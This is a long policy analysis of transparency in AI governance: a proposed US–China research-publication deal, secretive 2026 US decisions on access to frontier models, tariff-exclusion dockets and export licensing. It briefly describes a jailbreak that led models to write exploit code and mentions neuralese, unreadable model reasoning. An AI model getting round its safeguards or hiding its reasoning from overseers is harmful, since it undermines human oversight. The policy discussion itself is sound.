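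To discourage such discoveries, the team would have governments restrict algorithmic progress and let companies improve their models mainly with more chips, since a covert project can copy a published method but not a data centre. But if the deal failed, companies could quickly use the extra chips for the research it had held back, a problem the critic Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". To prevent this, the team wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres, for instance by putting American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. It also suggests studying a version of the plan that would mainly limit chips. The safety of publishing methods therefore depends on other parts of the plan that may be harder to carry out.

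Some methods could also be hazardous information, such as one that sharply cuts the compute needed for training. Alexander warns that once someone can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, agreements of this kind become impossible, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Yet the design includes no step for checking whether a method is dangerous before release. Anything in the transparent internal database can be released if somebody requests it and there is capacity to send it. Governments could then ban further work on a dangerous method, but people would already know how it works.

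The team agrees that discoveries are irreversible, and gives this as a reason to slow them down. It also considers published code less dangerous than published weights. A terrorist group could remove a finished model's refusals with far less compute than it would need to train a new model from the code. This is a good argument for withholding weights, but it is much weaker if a published method greatly reduces the compute needed for training. Governments could slow the spread of such a method by restricting it to cleared American and Chinese researchers, but both governments would still have it and either could use it in secret.

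Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the UK government, objects that the plan would weaken property rights and companies' incentives to develop new methods, a criticism reproduced in the original version of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. The team replied that losing the incentive to find new algorithms is "a feature, not a bug". It gives the example of neuralese, a way for models to reason in numbers that people cannot read. A company that suspects its rivals of developing neuralese has a motive to do the same, even if it would prefer readable reasoning. It has little reason to start if it can see that nobody is doing so and would have to share its own results at once. This is a plausible account of how publication could reduce the pressure to race. But Krier doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap, and anyone who shares his doubt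 will put more weight on the lost innovation.

AI 2040 also concedes that its proposal could discourage some safety research, because a company might avoid testing its models for misbehaviour if it had to publish embarrassing results.

Krier also fears abuse by governments. Plan A would put monitoring devices on data centre networks, and he argues that its checks are designed to catch countries breaking the deal, not officials misusing their powers. He doubts that the public in both countries could see what regulators were doing and why, as the plan promises, and asks whether the team knows how the Chinese state works. The team answered that the US government can already see into data centres and can restrict a model's export without showing the public how it decided. Publication would give outsiders some of the government's knowledge and let them check regulators' work by examining all the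 evidence behind a ban on a training method. The team did not answer the question about the Chinese state. If Beijing kept its reasons secret, outsiders could examine the research it had banned but would still have to guess at its motives.

Political feasibility is the hardest problem. The METR evaluator calls total research transparency "a very tall order", because the US government would have to make the world's most powerful companies give up their most valuable intellectual property, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. Current practice is far from total transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that developers' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the fall may partly reflect the new companies and questions added in the 2025 edition. Training data and training compute were among the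 subjects companies disclosed least about.

The team expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea, and gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he would now put more domestic regulation before the deal with China, because it may be easier to achieve and could make the deal more likely. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised the push for transparency but disagreed with other parts of the plan.

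In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a team member wrote that total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part" of Plan A and that less open arrangements would fit it too. The METR evaluator expects a more limited system based on outside audits. Filtered transparency would be one such system, but both sides would have to approve its reports before they left the data centre, so either government could block a passage showing that it had favoured its own companies.

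## The United States' unpublished decisions on access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began deciding who could use some frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and it published very little about its decisions. These decisions covered access to finished models, not training runs or pooled compute. But deciding who may use a model also determines whose inference jobs may run, so these cases show what outsiders can learn when officials approve some users, exclude others and don't publish the records.

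### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A model above a certain threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would consult other officials and then decide which models qualified.

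Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

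The order classifies the benchmarks but has no rule on whether the framework should be public. It also does not require the NSA director's designations to be published, and it provides no procedure for appealing them. Under Section 5(c), a routine clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation in court.

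### The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models

On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

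Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The public learned the stated reason from a leak, after Reuters saw a copy. The Reuters report, published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

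The letter invoked a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and nobody exports a copy. The department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority.

Anthropic later published far more about the case than the government did. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that the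 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own account for all of this.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Semafor first reported, in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Their names were in an annex to Lutnick's letter. In announcing the decision, Anthropic described them only as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026) wrote in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies they were.

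The letter explained little. Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the concerns about jailbreaking. Semafor also reported that officials had worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a specific reason to refuse one applicant, but the public heard it only as a rumour, which the company would find hard to answer.

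The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was back on sale the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners at first. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure safeguards were adequate. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

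The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that the company only sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is probably the better guide, since Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the companies' names or what kinds of organisation they were.

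OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer systems. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." Lutnick had announced the approval of Fable 5 only a week earlier.

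Later in July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the government would also have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, from The Next Web, relays the report. The approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The June order had called for a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. If CNBC's sources were right, the clearinghouse had also gained a power over access that the government had not published. Quartz reported that a White House official again described companies' participation as voluntary.

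### Whether this was licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The White House denies this, and the official who spoke to Axios in July cited the June order as a bar on mandatory licensing. However, Section 3(c) of the order only prevents anyone from reading that section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. It does not affect the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order and explicitly referred to a licence in its letters to Anthropic.

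"Licensing" therefore accurately describes how Anthropic's models were treated between 12 and 30 June. OpenAI's case is less clear because no published document required it to do anything, but it had just seen a competitor lose its main new product in an afternoon. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

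A licensing office has applications, outcomes and usually reasons. The public or Congress can demand to see these, even if the law keeps most of the file confidential, as US export-control law does. But if officials say they only hold voluntary conversations, they can also say there are no decisions to publish or refusals to appeal.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said the government did not plan to publish it.

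Some of the framework's contents leaked to Axios, which reported them in a further *Scoop*. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials review each model, with no single office in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them.

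The White House declined to comment to Axios and has not explained the secrecy. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not tell whether officials were protecting national security or simply did not want outside advice. There are good reasons to withhold some of the information. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass, and hackers could use a list of organisations with access to Mythos 5 to choose whose passwords to steal. But neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the name of the official who decides.

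De Mooy proposes roughly this division. She points out that the US government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The comparison works less well for AI than for hardware, because a developer cannot know whether its model exceeds a threshold on a secret test, whereas a manufacturer can measure its own chip. The public screen De Mooy suggests, based on computing power, would avoid this problem. For example, any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP could go to the classified tests, so developers would at least know in advance whether to expect a review.

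The secrecy drew objections from groups that otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said the framework is a rulebook for protecting the public and cannot work if only technology companies know it. Thierer fears a heavier burden on companies than under President Biden. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both, as well as Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its work. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says the public cannot judge the benchmarks or see which organisations helped shape the framework.

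Smaller and open-source laboratories worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has examined, even though the exclusion of open models spares them a review. Nolan reports that even companies working with open weights don't know whether they could choose to submit a model. Publishing the framework would answer that question without obvious harm to security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar point about governments. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

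By 9 September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to release the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had still not released it the next day, when CBS News covered the subject again in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had since reversed the decision. The institute tests advanced models for capabilities and risk of misuse. Anthropic lists it among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, so the request presumably came later or did not cover that work.

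Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, and the reasons for the request and its reversal are unknown. While in force, the request would have removed one of the few independent checks on the American assessments. A second government that tests the same model before release can notice if its results differ from the American results, even if neither government publishes them.

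### From October to December

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. In its first public demand, the task force told AI companies that reporting security incidents involving their models and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article mentions no penalties or means of monitoring compliance.

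According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that the incident reporting process still had to be developed, and the task force was considering whether to make it mandatory. He wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and the government, which would inform officials but not necessarily the public. Incident reports would also not cover decisions about who gets access to a model.

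The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. Counted from 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027, so the recommendations are not yet due in December 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also covers the demand for incident reports.

Congress could require more openness. Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. De Mooy describes two other bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department report serious incidents to congressional leaders and committees, which would extend disclosure beyond the executive branch but not necessarily to the public.

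### Which claims of favouritism outsiders could test

The record of the four main access decisions, and of the framework meant to replace such improvisation, looks like this:

| Decision | Criteria | Who had access | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred to foreigners, 12 June | None published | Nobody, after Anthropic withdrew both | General ground leaked; evidence known only from Anthropic | None mentioned; Anthropic negotiated |
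| Mythos 5 partly restored, 26 June | "Appropriate safeguards", from a leaked letter | More than 100 US organisations, names unpublished | Leaked, in general terms | None mentioned |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Unknown | About 20 companies, names unpublished | "Mythos-like" capability, from an unnamed source | None mentioned |
| Fable 5 released, 30 June | None published | Everyone | Lutnick's post; Anthropic's account of its new filter | Not needed |
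| Review framework, August | Benchmarks classified; a vague definition leaked | Trusted partners unknown | No public explanation of the secrecy | No enforceable right under the order |

The most serious suspicion is that the government punished Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Outsiders can compare some of the government's later treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. It sent Anthropic an order that threatened criminal penalties but sent OpenAI a request. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a restricted preview.

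The difference may have an innocent explanation. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of Amazon's report, so they had to act quickly, whereas OpenAI had been showing them GPT-5.6 for a month. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the correspondence.

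Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is the best evidence of unequal treatment, and outsiders could repeat it if they had Amazon's prompts. If the result held, it would show that the jailbreak revealed nothing unique to Fable 5, but the ban could still have been fair, because officials may have feared what a more capable model would do after a later, more serious jailbreak. Judging its fairness would require the government's assessments of both companies' models, and even then two cases could not establish a pattern.

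The suspicion that officials favoured large or well-connected customers can't be tested without a list of refusals. The published total is consistent with 110 organisations wanting Mythos 5 and the government turning away a few with poor security, but also with a thousand wanting it and the successful hundred having better lobbyists. The names of the approved organisations alone wouldn't show which happened. Anthropic's own list of Glasswing partners, chosen before the ban, is a partial substitute for a list of refusals. Comparing it with Lutnick's annex would show which partners the government had left out, though not why.

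The directive openly discriminated by nationality, and Anthropic described the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June as American. Foreign members of Glasswing could see that they were worse off, but they had no published conditions to meet and no date for a decision.

The claim that the framework favours established companies is already partly confirmed. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could study it in August, and most of their potential competitors could not, although Forlini's sources mention that some smaller companies attended. To find out whether this advantage affects the reviews themselves, outsiders would need to know at least which models developers had submitted, how long each review took and what restrictions followed.

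## US tariff exclusions: publishing each request and its outcome

Nobody could test whether the US government had favoured some would-be users of Mythos 5, because it published no list of refusals. A few years earlier, it had published the tariff exclusion requests it refused. When President Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which imposed the tariffs, to exclude particular products. USTR posted both the requests it granted and those it denied, and four finance researchers later used these records to test whether political donations had affected the outcomes.

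### What the docket showed

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) received about 53,000 tariff exclusion requests between 2018 and 2020 and denied 87% of them, according to *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Each request covered one product. The company had to describe the product, give its ten-digit customs code and sales figures, and explain why USTR should exclude it from the tariff. At first, USTR staff posted requests by hand on Regulations.gov, the federal website for public comments. From June 2019, companies filed them through a portal with its own public docket. Once a request was posted, anyone had 14 days to support or oppose it, and the applicant had seven days to reply. An American manufacturer could therefore dispute a claim that only Chinese factories made a product.

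As the last step, USTR posted a letter with its decision. If it denied the request, the letter gave the main reason, most often that the company had not shown severe economic harm. Approval letters gave no reason. An approval applied to any company importing the product, including the applicant's competitors.

### Matching requests to donations

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, began with 52,747 requests. They matched the applicants' names by hand to a database of listed companies' accounts and kept the 7,015 requests for which they had complete data. USTR had approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%.

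American companies cannot give money directly to candidates' campaigns, but they can sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from employees and passes them on. The study searched the records of OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, for a PAC belonging to each applicant or its parent company, and found one for about a third of applicants. It counts only donations and lobbying from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so companies could not have been paying for exclusions. It also divides each amount by the company's assets, because large companies tend to spend more on politics.

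The approvals alone would have been misleading, because successful and unsuccessful applicants had both given more to Republicans than to Democrats. For every $1 million of assets, successful applicants had given Republicans $3.80 on average and Democrats $0.31, while unsuccessful applicants had given $1.70 and $0.57. Corporate PACs in the sample generally favoured Republicans, so the twelvefold gap among successful applicants does not by itself show that a Republican administration rewarded its donors. The evidence of bias is the difference in donations between the two groups, which nobody could have calculated without the denials.

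To allow for other differences between applicants, the researchers used a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(approval) = Φ(β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + β₃L + controls)

R and D are the company's donations to Republicans and Democrats, and L is its lobbying spending, all relative to its assets. Φ converts the sum into a probability. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, approval is more likely for companies that donated more to Republicans and less likely for those that donated more to Democrats. The controls include the company's size, profitability, research spending and investment, whether it had a PAC, and whether it gave to both parties. The model also allows approval rates to differ between tariff lists, industries and broad product groups.

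A fuller version adds stand-ins for USTR's official criteria, which were harm to American interests, the lack of substitutes outside China, and whether the product mattered to Beijing's industrial plan, Made in China 2025. It gives these estimates:

| Difference between requests | Change in the chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Republican donations one standard deviation higher | +3.94 |
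| Democratic donations one standard deviation higher | −3.40 |
| Lobbying one standard deviation higher | +2.15 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |
| Finished product instead of a part or material | −1.71 |
| Product in the Made in China 2025 plan | −67.3 |

For a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which is typical of the sample, one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ) is about $44,000 in donations to Republicans and $13,000 to Democrats. The study estimates that an approval added about $51 million to the median applicant's market value. If the donations caused the difference, giving $44,000 to Republicans would have made a single request worth about $2 million more on average. The study attributes a net 94 of the 1,022 approvals to political spending.

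The last figure in the table isn't credible. Fotak and colleagues attribute it to USTR virtually never approving products in the Chinese plan, but in their own summary statistics those products made up 62% of approved requests. By the same statistics, USTR approved nearly a quarter of the requests for the plan's products and only 9% of the others. The explanation and the statistics can't both be right, and the researchers may have miscoded the variable. This hardly affects the main result, because the estimates for donations are almost the same in the version without the official criteria.

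### Better applications or different products

Companies that spend heavily on politics may also hire better trade lawyers. This could well explain the lobbying result, since lobbyists may legitimately give officials useful evidence. It explains the donation result less convincingly, because giving money to Democrats should not make an application worse. The researchers therefore conclude that politicians rewarded supporters and punished opponents, and a summary in ProMarket calls the evidence for such a trade in favours strong. But the study used simple facts from the forms, such as whether the applicant said substitutes existed, and did not measure the strength of the supporting documents.

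Differences between products could also explain the pattern. The study's online appendix, *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024), tests this with 1,836 requests in which several companies had applied under the same ten-digit code and received different decisions. Democratic donors still did clearly worse. Republican donors still did better, but that result was significant only at the lenient 10% level. This is the study's most convincing check, but it doesn't fully rule out product differences. Officials told GAO that a single code may cover 20 or more products, and USTR usually granted exclusions for narrower descriptions within a code, so two companies that used the same code may have been importing quite different things.

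The researchers also left out Republican-leaning states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and they controlled for the number of employees and exposure to political risk. The donation results held up, but the lobbying result became statistically insignificant in several of these versions, so it deserves less confidence.

The penalty for Democratic donors is hard to separate from the effect of Republican donations, because about three quarters of the requests from donor companies came from companies that gave to both parties. The appendix also estimates each effect separately. With the official criteria included, the Republican effect falls by almost half, and the Democratic effect falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. Fotak and colleagues call the estimates "fairly stable", which overstates their stability. The penalty is clear only in comparisons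 between companies that gave similar amounts to Republicans.

Evidence about personal connections to the administration is mixed. Companies had more success with their requests if they hired lobbyists who had worked for the administration at some point, but donors to Trump's inauguration did not. The study also cannot show who would have applied a political preference. Contractors did the first reviews, and the docket does not show whether anyone at USTR looked up an applicant's donations. The result warrants an explanation from USTR, but it does not prove that any particular official traded an exclusion for support.

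The study also covers only one administration. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were still obtaining data on the few exclusions processed under President Biden. GAO's own regression on approvals examined product characteristics, so it is not a replication.

If the study is right, publishing the decisions exposed the favouritism but did not prevent it. Investors seem to have expected it. When USTR approved a request from a company whose donations leaned less towards Republicans than most donors' did, its shares rose over five days by about 2.2% more than the market's movements would predict. Shares in donors that leaned more towards Republicans fell by 0.8% after an approval, presumably because investors had already expected the approval. These figures rest on only 254 approvals. The researchers presented early versions of the study from 2021, but the journal published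 it in January 2025, more than four years after USTR's last decision. In the meantime, a company unfairly denied an exclusion would have paid the tariff.

### Steel and aluminium

The Commerce Department ran a separate exclusion system for the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump imposed in March 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided on requests, and its International Trade Administration (ITA) advised on whether American producers could supply the metal instead. The department posted each request and let American producers object. The applicant could then file a rebuttal, and the objector could answer it.

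Companies could leave business secrets out of the public versions of these documents. Anyone who relied on confidential information in a rebuttal, or in the answer to one, had to include a public summary. The original objection did not need a summary, even though the rebuttal was the applicant's only chance to respond to it.

The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 115 requests that had drawn objections. Its 2021 report, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*, found that in 66 of these cases the objector claimed to have relevant confidential information but gave no public summary, and BIS denied all 66 requests. One applicant was denied four requests after two objectors described their plant capacity as confidential. The applicant could not check the objectors' claim, and the department had not checked it either, since ITA had neither requested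 nor received the figures.

Fotak and colleagues repeated their test on 14,671 steel and aluminium requests from listed companies. Commerce had approved 89% of them, and neither donations nor lobbying made a detectable difference. Objections sharply reduced the chance of approval and a lack of American production increased it, consistent with the official criteria. The researchers had expected less political distortion because this system had more transparency and more oversight, including by the inspector general.

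Publication alone cannot explain the difference, because USTR also posted its requests, comments and outcomes. The test may also have missed influence by the American steelmakers that objected to requests. They had the most to gain from a denial, but the test used the applicants' donations. If a well-connected steelmaker persuaded officials to accept a weak objection, the resulting denial would appear in the model as an ordinary use of the official criteria.

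### What auditors found in the files

There were signs of improper influence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence in the Section 232* (2019) covers more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested companies over 13 months. The department had no official record of what was discussed in any of them. Within days of hearing from an objector, BIS also changed a test for accepting requests, apparently without asking applicants for their views. In several other cases, it reconsidered posted approvals at an objector's request, although the rules allowed no appeals. The auditors found no evidence that BIS reversed any of these approvals, so the outcomes on the docket would have looked normal.

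The 2021 audit found that in 67 of the 115 cases, ITA had not recorded its reasons for deciding whether American supply was sufficient. In one case, two ITA experts concluded that an objector's welded pipe could not replace the seamless pipe an applicant needed. ITA recommended denial anyway and could not explain why. Senior officials could change a recommendation without giving a reason, and staff then altered the case documents to support the change. All 115 cases involved objections, and the auditors picked 15 of them deliberately, so the rate of missing reasons across all requests may have been lower.

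BIS changed its published reasons for several denials without marking or announcing the changes. People who downloaded the same decision at different times could therefore have received different explanations. An archive of every version would have exposed the changes.

GAO found that USTR's contractors spent a total of about 18 to 30 minutes on the first two reviews of each request. The General Counsel, USTR's chief lawyer, then made a recommendation to the Trade Representative, who never overruled it. One memorandum contained 4,416 recommended denials. The General Counsel's recommendation was the most important step in the process and the least explained. The reviewers' internal database had a field for the General Counsel's comments, but it was empty in every file GAO examined, including one in which the General Counsel had changed a recommended denial to an approval.

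GAO examined only 12 exclusion files and four extension files, so it could not estimate how often such problems occurred. To check for consistency, USTR reviewers were supposed to compare all of a company's requests before the General Counsel saw them. GAO found that in two of 11 cases they did so afterwards, and in another two they did not record the date. When USTR later decided whether to extend the exclusions it had granted, it let 75% of them expire without publishing reasons. USTR accepted GAO's recommendations and, according to GAO, wrote down its procedure for extensions in February 2022, well after it had finished using the procedure.

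The auditors and the finance researchers found different things because they had different evidence. The researchers could compare thousands of outcomes but could not see the meetings. The auditors could see how officials had handled individual cases, but they could not have detected a difference of four percentage points between donors from 115 files at Commerce and 16 at USTR. An AI authority that published its outcomes would still need auditors with access to its files, and its officials would have to record their meetings so that the auditors could review them.

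### The tariffs since 2025

Trump stopped new requests for exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs in February 2025. Commerce has since taken requests for "inclusions", in which American producers ask it to extend the tariffs to more products. *Information Collection, Inclusions to the Section 232 National Security Adjustments to Imports* (National Foreign Trade Council, 2025) gives trade associations' comments on the paperwork for these requests. The requests can show which producers want protection, but not which importers sought relief and failed to get it.

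The president has also granted exemptions directly. In April 2025, for example, he exempted smartphones and computers from his new tariffs on most countries. The list of exempt goods was public, but there was no docket of applications. Researchers could still check whether the makers of those goods had donated to the president, but they could not make the comparison the earlier study relied on, between these companies and those that asked for exemptions and did not get them.

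### Where the comparison with AI fails

The tariff study had far more cases than an AI authority is likely to produce. It dropped 87% of the requests because data were missing or the company was not listed on a stock market, which still left 7,015. A licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have produced roughly thirty decisions by 2025, too few for a model with this many controls.

The researchers also relied on public information from outside the docket. American law requires PACs to disclose their donations, and customs codes sort products into standard categories. Researchers studying an international AI authority would have neither kind of information. If a government won approval for its national champion by offering a concession in another negotiation, no public database would record the offer, and no agreed code would show whether two training runs were similar enough to compare.

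Tariff exclusion requests contained little information that could help someone cause harm. A company that wanted to import parts for charcoal grills could describe their size and material, and the worst likely result of publishing those details was that a competitor learned about its suppliers. An equally precise description of a training run might include the method that made it dangerous. USTR could let any US manufacturer challenge an applicant's technical claims, but an AI authority might have to let only a few cleared experts do so.

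## Export licences: closed files, published statistics and shared refusals

Export licensing resembles the approval of AI workloads more closely than tariff exclusions do, because the files may contain technical or military information that could help an adversary. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handled the steel exclusions, also decides whether American companies may export dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses and include advanced AI chips. The law requires it to keep these licences secret. Britain publishes detailed statistics on its licensing decisions without naming anyone. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty exporting states, tell one another in confidence about licences they refuse.

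### The American confidentiality rule

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code) requires the government to withhold licence applications, licences, BIS's decisions and any information about those decisions. It also covers evidence from investigations and information that the United States exchanges with other governments under international agreements. No one can obtain any of this through a freedom of information request.

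The Secretary of Commerce, whose department grants and refuses licences, may release information if he decides that this is in the national interest. He can therefore publicise a popular decision and keep quiet about an awkward one. The department used the same act for its June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models, so the rule may well cover the records of that decision. A refused exporter would also struggle to get an explanation in court, because the next section of the code exempts licensing from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies.

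BIS publishes annual totals of the applications it approves, denies or returns without a decision. It also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and gives a ground for each listing. An outsider can look up which Chinese companies the US government distrusts, but not which of them it has licensed. The list can also be incomplete for reasons that outsiders don't see. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the Commerce Department had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, a July 2026 Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

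### How the H20 and H200 decisions came out

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with US performance limits. In April 2025 the company said in a stock-market filing that the US government now required a licence for the chip, and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. In August the press reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences, as Mint's *US Democrats probe Nvidia's China chip sales deal with Trump admin* recounts. BIS's annual totals would not have shown either event.

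In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Each sale still needed a licence. Nearly three months later, a Commerce official told a House committee that, to his understanding, the department had approved none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the department had cleared around ten Chinese companies. Its sources said these included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

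Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". That could be because BIS approved few sales, or because it approved many but few chips were delivered. Reuters' reporting suggested the second explanation. On the day of the testimony, it reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms had also been approved to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. The New York Times later reported that the Chinese government had been slow to let its companies buy. Kessler's statement was probably accurate, but anyone who took it as evidence that BIS was turning buyers away would have been misled.

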